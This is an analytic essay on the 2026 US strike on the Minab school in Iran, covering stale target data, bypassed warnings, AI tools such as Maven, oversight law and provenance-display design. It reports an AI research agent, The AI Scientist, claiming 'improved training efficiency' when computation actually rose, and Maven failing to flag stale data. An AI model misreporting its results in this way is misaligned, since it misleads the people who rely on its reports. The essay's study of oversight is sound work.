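The official target database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the DIA oversees. It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. According to Bloomberg, at least two databases where analysts record what they see in images have never been connected to it. To update the target's entry, someone would have had to find the 2019 note in one system and enter the correction in another.

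The Pentagon plans to replace MIDB with the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which would use machine learning to automate more of this work. MARS is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. A new database would help only if the other tools could send it corrections. In an unpublished targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, the Pentagon tells staff to share standardised intelligence instead of relying on local databases, but acknowledges that no single solution has emerged.

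Manual updating also means that low-priority targets get little attention. In the mid-2010s, some target data for Syria were 10 to 20 years out of date, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to fix them. The Times reported that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA either, because the agency was concentrating on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, described targeting as a moribund career field and said he could barely find people for it in 2017.

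A second list could have protected the school. The Pentagon keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals, mosques and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon office that updated them, told the AP that people there knew the list was out of date. He said the updates stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff.

### A seven-year-old image

According to The New York Times, targeting staff used images that were seven years old. An image from about 2019 should already have shown the school's fence, entrances and play area. Unless the image was unclear or older than reported, the label "military" must have been more out of date than the image.

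A target entry can have a recent image but an old judgment about what the site is. A clerk could attach a new photograph to the Minab entry every month without anyone reconsidering what the building was. Several reviews of the site after 2019 reportedly left the label unchanged, so a recent review date could also have been falsely reassuring.

### Warnings that commanders bypassed

CNN reported in July 2026 that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. The warnings were part of the platform that staff used to develop targets, and they called for someone to verify the old intelligence again. Two of CNN's three sources said that commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school (Cohen, *US military hasn’t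 conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

If that account is right, the display showed a correct warning to people who had the authority to wait. The failure came afterward, when nobody made the check and the commanders went ahead anyway.

It isn't publicly known what the alerts looked like, whether one appeared beside the Minab entry when a commander approved it, or how many other targets had them. If hundreds of Iranian targets carried the same alert, it would not have distinguished the school from a real barracks, and it might have had as little effect as the "Verify" prompt in Skitka's flight simulation.

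Bloomberg reported that the intelligence agencies took more than a year to refresh several thousand outdated North Korean targets from 2017, so a full update of the Iranian list was impossible in the last days before the war. Briefly checking a recent image of each target would have been much faster. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or one ten-hour shift for 25 analysts. These checks would not have caught every mistake, but they could have caught something as visible as a painted playground.

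The military also usually has people review targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and they can send anything odd for computer comparison of old and new images, according to the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target, is optional, but one former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used vetting.

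Many officers shared the duty to verify the data, which made it easy for each to assume that someone else had. The Times compares the strike to the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three people. The CIA had mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin".

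### Did AI contribute to the mistake?

The first reports largely cleared AI. Officials told the Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had built and maintained the target list over decades, saying they had missed public information about the school and subtle changes in satellite images. Albergotti argues that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake. A simple internet search might have been enough to identify the school, since Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

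Some of Albergotti's account now looks doubtful. Albergotti wrote that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to question the target, but CNN's sources later described warnings that gave them a reason. Albergotti also wrote that the military mostly used AI for unknown or moving targets, but Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the campaign's top-priority targets.

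In September, Bloomberg published a longer investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The officials cited outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, according to the summary in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). By this account, Maven's recommended targets for the first day included the site, which military records still described as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Maven cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and some Central Command staff put too much confidence in its recommendations.

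*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's investigation, reports that some staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but that it did not do so for Minab. That would be an error of omission in Skitka's sense. The headline goes too far, because the Pentagon has not publicly blamed AI, and the officials who spoke to Bloomberg listed AI as one failure among several.

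Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first claim may correctly describe the contract, but there is still a serious problem, because some officers apparently thought the software was doing a job that Palantir said wasn't its responsibility.

The accounts also disagree about Claude, the language model used with Maven at the time. The Times reported that Claude did not directly create targets but helped to identify points of interest. According to earlier reports cited by The Decoder, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither account shows that Claude had anything to do with the Minab entry.

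Semafor's and Bloomberg's explanations are largely compatible. The wrong label did not come from AI, and it would have misled officers using paper files too. Maven could then have passed the label on and left people less time to notice the error. It is still unclear whether those officers would have looked at a new image if preparing the list had still taken hours. Bloomberg's sources worked on the inquiry, so they are better evidence of what it found than sources who spoke less than three weeks after the strike. But without the report, outsiders cannot tell how much weight the investigators gave to each failure.

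Staff cuts may also have mattered. Bloomberg reported that no civilian-harm specialist had assessed the site before the strike. According to Erfan's summary, Bloomberg also reported that Central Command's team of these specialists had shrunk from ten people to one. Captain Tim Hawkins, the command's spokesman, denied reports that only one person was doing this work but gave no other number, according to TribLIVE.

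### What officials have confirmed

Evidence that does not rely on anonymous officials also indicates that an American missile hit the school. Investigators at Bellingcat, a group that analyses public images and video, located footage of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the base next door on the same day, and munitions experts judged fragments to be consistent with a Tomahawk, according to Just Security. The United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. The UN fact-finding mission also attributed the strike to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime.

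American officials have confirmed much less on the record. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Cooper has testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. President Trump first blamed Iran. He later said that old intelligence or an American mistake might have led to the strike, but doubted that any report could be conclusive.

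An outside general reportedly submitted the investigation to Central Command in April. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, that by July the command still had not released it and lawmakers were demanding the findings. In October, Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections. By comparison, when an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

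CNN's sources also said that nobody had ordered the standard third stage of damage assessment, in which DIA analysts would review all the relevant images and other intelligence. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews from that investigation, according to the same sources, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used them to avoid similar mistakes.

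### Changes since the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has added more open-source information about civilian activity and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

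The open-source information is probably the most useful change, because business listings and street maps come from different sources than the military database. There are no public figures on how many civilian sites the new checks find or how often they raise false alarms. Staff who previously expected Maven to catch old data may now treat the absence of a flag as clearance, and the new checks would give them a better excuse to do so.

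Maven still can't correct the official databases. If it flags a school, a person has to enter the change in MIDB, or the next planner who consults that database will find the site still listed as a military target.

### What a better display could have prevented

If the analyst's tool had been connected to the target database, the screen could have shown "identified as a school, 2019" beside the military label. This would have been much harder to dismiss than a warning that the data were old, because it concerned a single building and gave a reason to remove it from the list. Military experts told Albergotti that a target identified as a school would have been taken off the list. A better display, with access to the note, had a better chance of fixing the missing connection than any of the other reported failures.

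It would have worked only because someone had written the note. If a barracks had become a clinic and no analyst had noticed, even a perfect display could show only the old label and its date, so the reviewer would still need a new image and someone to look at it.

A display also could not have made commanders wait. According to CNN's sources, they had already chosen to move quickly despite a correct warning. Software that blocked the release of any target until an analyst had checked a recent image would have been a stronger safeguard, but senior commanders could probably have ordered staff to override that too.

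## Can human oversight be meaningful without visible sources?

An officer who sees only a conclusion before signing can satisfy a rule that requires human approval. Whether that approval is meaningful depends on what an overseer needs to know, and laws and military policies differ a lot on this. Most cover what a system's makers must record or explain about the system in general, but none plainly entitles the person approving a conclusion to see its sources.

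### European law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most detailed requirements. They cover "high-risk" systems, including some that police use to assess evidence and some that banks use to score borrowers. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically, so that makers and users can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. For most of these systems, it doesn't specify which inputs to log. But for remote biometric identification, such as finding a suspect's face in footage of a crowd, the log must include the database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the match.

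Article 13 requires the maker to supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, its known limitations and how to interpret its output. A buyer could learn from them that the software does badly with old images, but not whether a particular conclusion is based on one.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. A regulator could argue that an officer who mistakes three copies of one report for three independent sources has not interpreted the output correctly. But the article doesn't mention sources, and a manufacturer could reply that a clear explanation of what "88%" means is enough.

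These three articles do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 pushed back the deadlines, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems as 2 December 2027. Systems built into products have until 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay is meant to allow time to prepare technical standards first.

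The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could therefore use the warehouse system without following any of these articles, but a police force using similar software to plan raids would probably have to comply from December 2027.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to automated decisions about people. 2018 guidance from EU data protection authorities comes closest to defining "meaningful" oversight. Under this guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An officer who saw only a percentage would fail that test. But the guidance is about personal data, and the GDPR does not cover military operations.

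An Austrian customer was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain, in intelligible terms, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Providing a mathematical formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claimed that some of the information was a trade secret, it had to give that information to a court or data protection authority, which would decide what the customer could see.

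The GDPR entitles people who ask to any available information about the source of personal data that a company did not collect from them. This right belongs to the person a decision affects, and the employee who reviews the decision has no equivalent right.

### Pentagon policy

The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, include one called "traceable". Under this principle, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and the methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. This requires some record of where data came from. But "relevant personnel" could mean engineers or auditors, so the officer approving a target might never see that record.

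The principles still officially underlie the Pentagon's approach to responsible AI, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The department's January 2026 strategy put more emphasis on speed and on models without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. Defense One (2026) pointed out that the strategy does not mention ethical use.

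Few people are available to put the principles into practice. The Pentagon office overseeing responsible AI had filled three of its ten positions as of February 2026 (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four said their project had no requirements matching the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, 2026).

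*Autonomy in weapon systems*, the Department of Defense's separate policy for weapons (Directive 3000.09), requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. According to a March note by the Congressional Research Service (2026), the human judgment required is about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require a human in the loop.

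The directive applies only to weapons, so software that recommends a target for an officer to approve seems to fall outside it, even if the recommendation largely determines where the missile lands.

It is unclear whether the 2023 text is still current. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, an official list, dates the directive to 25 January 2023. A presidential memorandum reportedly ordered an update by about September 2026. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, reported an update but could not tell whether it was the ordered update or an earlier revision. A researcher quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) said that the executive branch can waive or quietly revise such directives without Congress.

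Congress has considered closing the gap. A provision in the House's 2026 defence bill would extend the directive to AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about using force, and would require auditability and traceability, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). The Senate's version would legally require human judgment but does not specify what that judgment would involve, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* questions whether human control is meaningful if operators approve only a system's final outputs without examining the data, assumptions and steps behind them. It also finds that the Senate proposals give little guidance on which records to keep so that investigators can reconstruct a decision.

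### The duty to verify targets

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to check what they are attacking, though it does not mention software logs. Under Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

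"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. Waiting two days for a new image might not be feasible in a battle, but reading the date on an old image takes seconds if the date is on the screen. A provenance display therefore makes it harder to argue that checking was impractical.

The protocol also requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that a school or house is not in military use. This protects people only if someone has a doubt. An officer who sees the label "military facility" with no date or source may not doubt it, as could have happened with the Minab school.

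It is hard to hold anyone responsible when bad information passes through several people. In 2000 a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal. It said commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets. But it advised against holding the aircrew or senior leaders criminally responsible for bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, because others had given them the wrong information. That seems fair to the aircrew, but it means leaders can escape blame by not knowing where their information came from.

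The same uncertainty applies to AI. At a Senate hearing, a Pentagon general said that any system the department buys must comply with the law of armed conflict. Senator Mark Kelly replied that the law might not be clear on systems that make targeting decisions, according to a transcript from his office.

| Rule | Must someone record provenance? | Must the reviewer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Partly, through event logs | No |
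| AI Act, Article 13 | No | No, only general information about the system |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No | Not expressly |
| GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling | No general duty to record it | No, but the person affected can request it |
| Pentagon "traceable" principle | Yes, in general terms | Only if the reviewer counts as "relevant personnel" |
| Directive 3000.09 | In general terms, for weapons only | Only if the reviewer counts as "relevant personnel" |
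| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | No | Not expressly, but the reviewer must do everything feasible to verify the target |

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-supported decisions, because AI also reduces the time available to intervene, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The hearing was apparently the one announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, with witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and research institutes. Their testimony was expert opinion, mostly from critics of current practice, not a finding by Congress. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made a similar case to the armed services committees in June 2026. In its *NDAA Letter to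 SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the group asked for a human decision made with "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment", but did not specify whether that information has to include the sources.

### Two warehouses, one figure

Sources should be visible because an officer who sees only an estimate can't tell whether it counts the same report more than once. For example, the officer's screen might show an 88% chance of weapons in each of two warehouses. Three independent informants reported weapons in the first, so 88% is the right estimate. The second has only one informant, whose story arrived three times, so the estimate should be 31%.

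Any rule the officer applies to that figure will treat the two warehouses the same way. If the officer sends back 30% of such estimates out of caution, they will catch 30% of the inflated ones and delay 30% of the sound ones. Being stricter raises both percentages equally. More time, training or authority helps only if the officer uses it to find more information.

An officer who sees only a conclusion can still judge whether it is plausible. Someone who knows the town might reject a claim that its only hospital is a missile depot. But false corroboration and outdated data tend to produce plausible conclusions, such as that a warehouse contains weapons or that a building beside a naval base belongs to the navy.

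Human Rights Watch argues that operators of autonomous weapons may be unable to scrutinise the targets a system recommends if they don't understand how it reached its conclusions. Retired Air Force general David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI supporting the chain of decisions that leads to a strike and AI controlling it. That distinction matters less if the officer can't tell a sound recommendation from an inflated one, because the software has then effectively made the choice.

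This is a strong argument, but it shows only that the officer needs some information besides the conclusion. Provenance is one kind, and the objections to the precondition claim are about whether other kinds would work as well.

### Relying on measured accuracy

People rightly rely on many instruments whose readings they can't trace. A doctor can act on a blood test without knowing who made the chemicals, because laboratories regularly test their equipment on samples with known values. Similarly, an officer could rely on the warehouse system if its 88% estimates had proved right 88% of the time. A Senate bill proposed by Elissa Slotkin applies this idea to autonomous weapons. According to Just Security, it would let the defence secretary waive a ban on their use of lethal force without appropriate human judgment only if, among other conditions, their error rate was no higher than that of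 trained human operators.

For a system with stable inputs and plenty of feedback, I expect this to work better than asking a busy person to read sources.

 

A track record applies only to the mix of cases in which it was measured. Suppose 5% of the system's 88% estimates rest on one repeated report and the rest are sound. About 85% of the buildings will then contain weapons, which is close enough to 88% that few people would worry. If an allied service starts passing on more second-hand reports and the share rises to 40%, only about 65% of the buildings will contain weapons. The system will still display 88%, and its track record from before the change will still look good.

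Conditions can also change in simpler ways, such as the weather. Just Security reports that in early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. An officer who knew only the overall figure would trust a detection from a snowy day too much. More generally, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that AI systems' behaviour cannot be reliably predicted in conditions unlike those they were trained in.

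Pilots can use an altimeter, which works out height from air pressure, without knowing how it was built, but they need to set it to the local pressure. An error of 10 hectopascals in that setting puts the reading off by nearly 300 feet. An officer who relies on a system's track record likewise needs to know whether the current case resembles the tested ones, which depends on the data behind it. Software could check this automatically and block an estimate based on, say, images taken in snow. The officer would then not need to see those details, but the software would catch only the differences its designers had anticipated.

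Establishing a low error rate also takes many cases. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 2% therefore takes about 150 tests without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A new model or data feed can make the old tests irrelevant. Laboratories can run more samples, but a military command often cannot find out what was in a building, especially after destroying it.

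### Checking the conclusion another way

The officer could ignore the system's sources and collect separate evidence. If a drone films workers carrying sofas into the warehouse and customers carrying them out, the officer can catch the error without knowing how the software arrived at 88%. This is a counterexample to the claim that meaningful oversight requires visible sources.

Checking against new evidence works only if that evidence is strong enough to decide the question by itself. Suppose the drone footage shows nothing suspicious, which is five times as likely if the building holds no weapons as if it does. An officer who combines this with the 88% gets odds of 64 to 45, or 59%, and would still think weapons were more likely than not. Starting from the correct 31%, the same footage gives odds of 4 to 45, or 8%. Weak new evidence leaves much of the original error in place, and the officer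 may feel more confident for having checked.

The new evidence must also be independent of the old. If the officer phones the allied service for a second opinion, the answer may come from the same informant. To rule this out, someone has to know which sources the system used.

A House bill from July 2026 would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This is sensible, but a non-AI source isn't necessarily independent of the AI system's sources. The outdated military database entry for the Minab school, for example, was not an AI output. If a system had drawn on that entry, a commander could have "verified" its recommendation by looking up the same entry. It would be better to require a source that the system had not used, although the system would then have to list its sources.

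The AI Act comes closer to requiring a separate check. Article 14 normally requires two people to separately verify each match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. The reviewers can compare the faces themselves, which is easier than establishing what is inside a closed building.

Separate checks also take time, and a command that adopted AI to save staff may not want to provide people to make them.

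### Auditing samples

Another option is to leave individual approvals unchanged and have specialists examine a random sample. Suppose 7 of a day's 340 estimates are faulty and the specialists thoroughly check 50. They have about a two-thirds chance of examining at least one faulty estimate. If the fault rate stays the same, the chance rises to more than 99% over five days.

That is a good way to discover a problem in a system, and it could lead to a remedy that protects every later case. But each faulty estimate has only a 15% chance of being in the sample, so about 30 of the 35 over the five days would go through without an audit. This may be acceptable for a company that occasionally sends customers the wrong invoice, since it can correct the invoices afterwards, but nobody can undo a strike.

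Auditors need provenance too. An auditor who receives only the 88% figure has no more information than the officer did. Sampling changes who looks at the sources and when, which can be sensible if the auditors have more time and higher security clearance. The system must still keep records for every case, because nobody knows in advance which ones the auditors will choose.

### Approving, auditing, contesting and stopping

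The precondition claim is therefore too broad for oversight in general, but it is right about some kinds of oversight.

A reviewer approving a single case usually needs to see the provenance of a conclusion that combines many sources that change over time. The exceptions are when the reviewer has decisive separate evidence, or when good testing covers the conditions of the case and something checks that those conditions still hold. A blood test can fall under the second exception. A wartime target estimate built from informants, allied reports and old images rarely will, so the officer needs either the sources or a new look at the building.

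An analyst could examine the sources on the officer's behalf if the analyst can delay the decision and the officer knows what the analyst checked. If the analyst can only add a comment that the officer may never open, nobody is overseeing the evidence.

Auditing a system for accuracy does not always require provenance. Auditors can compare its conclusions with what turned out to be true, and might find that those it rated 88% likely were right only 65% of the time. They need the provenance records to find out why and to identify other conclusions with the same fault. They can do this without any change to the officer's screen, as long as they can see the records themselves.

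Contesting a decision requires disclosure to the person affected or to someone acting for them. The EU court suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result. This is useful to a borrower whose data are correct, but it would not reveal that the unpaid debt belongs to someone else with the same name. To discover that, the borrower needs to see the data and preferably where they came from. People in a building that an army has targeted cannot contest the decision beforehand. Afterwards, survivors and investigators depend on what the military recorded and is willing to release. A bill by Senator Kelly would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions, according to Just Security, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the Pentagon will see them.

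Stopping a system often doesn't require provenance. An operator who sees the software label every building in a town as a barracks can switch it off without knowing the cause, and waiting to trace the sources could do harm. Switching a system off can also be risky, for instance if it is defending a ship against missiles, so the operator still needs to know what will happen when it shuts down. Provenance becomes necessary when someone wants to turn the system back on, because they have to find the faulty input and withdraw the conclusions based on it.

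## What should a provenance display show?

The provenance record behind one fused conclusion can run to thousands of entries, and an officer with hundreds of conclusions to approve won't read them all. Designers have to decide which few facts go on the first screen and which stay a click or two away. Analysts' accounts of their own work are a good place to start, but they aren't enough, because people can ask for information that doesn't help them catch errors.

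### What analysts ask for

For *Analytic Provenance in Practice*, Madanagopal, Ragan and Benjamin (2019) interviewed 14 people with at least five years of experience in data analysis, most of them in intelligence, satellite imagery or cyber-security. The researchers avoided the word "provenance" in their questions so as not to lead participants towards it. Eleven participants later rated the problems in their work, and a lack of provenance was rated critical for almost every task. The researchers were suspicious of such a convenient result and went back to ask why.

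One senior analyst told Madanagopal and colleagues that validating a colleague's work takes more than the final result, and that the steps behind it are crucial. Yet some of the documentation analysts inherit contains only the input data and the result. People who worked in shifts spent about an hour a day briefing their replacements, and anyone who later doubted a finding had to wait a whole shift to ask the person who made it. Madanagopal and colleagues suggest that working analysts may want detailed records while managers may prefer a summary. The officer who signs is closer to a manager, but still needs access to the details when the summary looks wrong.

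In *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues asked six experienced defence intelligence analysts to describe one memorable task. Four said they recorded their judgments and caveats and kept an audit trail back to the source reports. The researchers also warn against automating too much of the reading. Analysts learn what is normal in their field by reading raw reports, so software that turned every report into database entries would save time but could leave them less able to notice something odd. An analyst who has only seen the entry "weapons present" has little chance to learn how little evidence the report behind it may contain. This is a good reason for a display to lead back to the original reports.

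CREST, a British centre for security research, defines explanation in *Understanding the Problem of Explanation When Using AI in Intelligence Analysis* as the process by which people and AI systems establish common ground. The report's guidelines call for explanations that cover the relevant causes and features, suit the audience, let the user take part and, where necessary, help the user act. *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI* (Baber, McCormick and Apperly, 2022) adds that users must be able to challenge an explanation, and distinguishes two kinds of challenge. The officer might dispute that the informant saw crates at this particular warehouse, or might accept that and ask why the crates should mean weapons, since they could also hold furniture. A list of sources helps with the first challenge, but for the second the officer needs to see how far each report moved the estimate.

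### Faults and the items that expose them

Each item on the screen should earn its place by exposing a fault that the reviewer could do something about.

| Item | Fault it exposes | Evidence that showing it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Number of independent origins | One source counted several times | Reasoning only |
| Date of each observation | Outdated input behind a recent review date | Reasoning, supported by the Minab case |
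| Source descriptor | Weak source or missing caveat | Indirect: cadets responded to labels, but the labels did not predict accuracy |
| Processing steps, with the model responsible | Wrong calculation, mismatched records or unsuitable model | One experiment, which also marked errors in red |
| Contrary and omitted evidence | One-sided selection | Experiments with mixed results |
| Sources the conclusion depends on most | Conclusion that rests on a doubtful source | Reasoning only |
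| Unresolved warnings | Known problem that nobody has fixed | Experiments: specific marks changed ratings, general reminders failed |

Every item should also link to the passage behind it. Readable source text has better experimental support than most of the table.

The count of origins needs a separate entry for "unknown". If the software treats an undisclosed origin as a new one, it may count the same origin twice, which is the error the count is meant to expose.

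Contrary evidence is harder to display because a system may have the evidence and still ignore it. *From Fluent to Verifiable* describes a case in which The AI Scientist, a program that runs experiments and writes papers, was asked to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Accuracy rose, but training took 23% more computation and 18% more time, and the program still reported "improved training efficiency". Independent evaluators spent hours reconstructing what had happened. To expose the problem, a display would have to put the original goal beside both the accuracy and computation results, because a link from the claim to the accuracy results alone would have worked without revealing the extra computation.

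Omitted evidence is also hard to show because software can list only what it found. A report of "no contrary evidence" means little unless the display also lists where the software looked.

Software can find the sources that matter most by recalculating an estimate without each origin in turn, as Friedman and colleagues let users do. CREST's short guide *AI and System Developers* recommends similar "what-if" tests, such as a loan applicant asking what would happen if their outgoings were lower. A language model's conclusion has no formula to recalculate, so someone has to run the model again. At least one 2025 tool lets users return to a checkpoint, change something and replay the run. But one replay proves little, because the same model can give different answers to the same question.

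The guide also puts the limit of working memory at roughly five to nine features, or four to six groups, so seven items are already a lot for one screen. It warns that people are good at inventing a story to fit the features they see, especially a story they already believed. Designers should therefore choose the items before anyone sees the case, because the officer will probably be convinced if software picks the facts that best explain the 88%.

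### Full graphs and layered summaries

A full provenance graph shows every source and processing step. An investigator needs that detail after a mistake, but Madanagopal and colleagues note that such graphs become harder to understand as they grow.

Showing more history can also narrow what a reviewer looks at. In *The Influence of Visual Provenance Representations on Strategies*, Block, Esmaeili and colleagues (2022) gave 36 students half an hour to continue another analyst's investigation into whether arms dealers had spread a disease. Of the 103 documents, 16 were relevant. Every student received the first analyst's notes, which were only partly correct. One group also saw the history of the analyst's searches and highlights, and another saw how many documents the analyst had read about each country.

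A researcher scored the students' written conclusions, partly on whether they recognised the first analyst's errors, and found no systematic differences between the groups. With 12 students in each group and writing that varied widely, the study could easily have missed a difference. However, students with the search history devoted a smaller share of their reading to documents the first analyst had not opened than students with only the notes. That reading pattern suits verifying the analyst's work, but not looking for what the analyst missed.

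A layered summary starts with a few facts and lets the user open the detail behind each. *AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents one for AI agents that carry out long data analyses. Cards on a timeline show what the agent plans to do and what it has finished. Each finished card opens into separate findings, and each finding leads to the code, charts and output behind it. Users can also pause or stop a line of work. In one trial, a social-media analyst paused two of the agent's plans, read them, ended one and let the other continue.

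Twelve students rated AdaLens 87 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. When they could explore freely, 11 reopened earlier findings and examined the data or evidence behind them. That is far more checking than most people do with chatbot citations, although these students had just had a tutorial and knew the researchers were recording them. Four complained of clutter, and an expert in a separate trial found it easy to get lost between related results far apart on the timeline.

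Liu and colleagues did not test whether users caught errors. AdaLens also traces columns of data rather than individual rows, so it would not show that three rows in a "reports" column came from one informant. In *CrowdTrace*, Li, Belghith and colleagues (2021) present an earlier tool, designed for analysis divided among many online workers, that helps a user trace a problem back through the steps. Their user study was also favourable.

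### Warnings and approval blocks

Another design shows nothing unless an automatic check fails. This avoids clutter and suits quick decisions, but people who see too many false warnings may start to ignore all of them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Suppose 10 of a day's 200 conclusions are seriously faulty, and the checks flag 9 of these along with 19 of the 190 sound ones. Staff would see 28 warnings, about 68% of them false. If the system improved until only 4 conclusions were faulty, about 85% of the warnings from the same checks would be false.

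Designers can show fewer warnings by limiting them to problems that could change the decision. An old newspaper article that adds nothing to the estimate doesn't need a warning. Each warning should also name the specific problem, such as "no image since the building changed owner" rather than "data may be old", so the officer knows what to check.

A screen without warnings can also mislead. Baber and colleagues describe an experiment in which people managed road traffic with advice from a computer that was sometimes wrong. They often didn't notice when the computer referred to a different junction or misread a graph. The researchers consider this problem especially serious when a computer is right more than about 80% of the time, because people still need to examine its advice closely. A display should therefore distinguish checks that passed from checks that never ran.

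The strictest design blocks approval until someone has rechecked a flagged input. *From Fluent to Verifiable* recommends something similar for research agents, with software keeping unverified claims out of later work. The paper answers the objection that this causes delay by arguing that a short check saves much more time than it takes, but it gives no measurements. The argument is persuasive for a strike planned days ahead, because a strike can't be undone, but weaker if the target is a missile launcher about to fire.

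A command could allow urgent overrides and require a named officer to give a reason for each. The bypassed warnings at Minab suggest that senior people may use overrides whenever they are in a hurry, so someone outside the chain of command should review how often they do. The recheck should be hard to click through. For example, the software could require the reviewer to say what the building is used for, based on a new image, before showing the database label.

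I would show the officer a layered summary with a few specific warnings, and block approval only for the most serious warnings. Auditors should have the full graph. No experiment has compared this combination with the alternatives.

### The warehouse display

The first screen for the warehouse might look like this:

| Part of the screen | What the officer reads |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | Weapons in the building: 31%. Confidence: low |
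| Origins | Three reports, one informant |
| Oldest input | Image of the building, six years old |
| Source | Saw long crates from across the road in March; they might have held rifles |
| Depends most on | Informant: 10% without this source. Image: 4% to 80% if the building's use has changed |
| Contrary evidence | None found in military records. Business listings not searched |
| Open warning | No recent image. Approval blocked until someone checks one |

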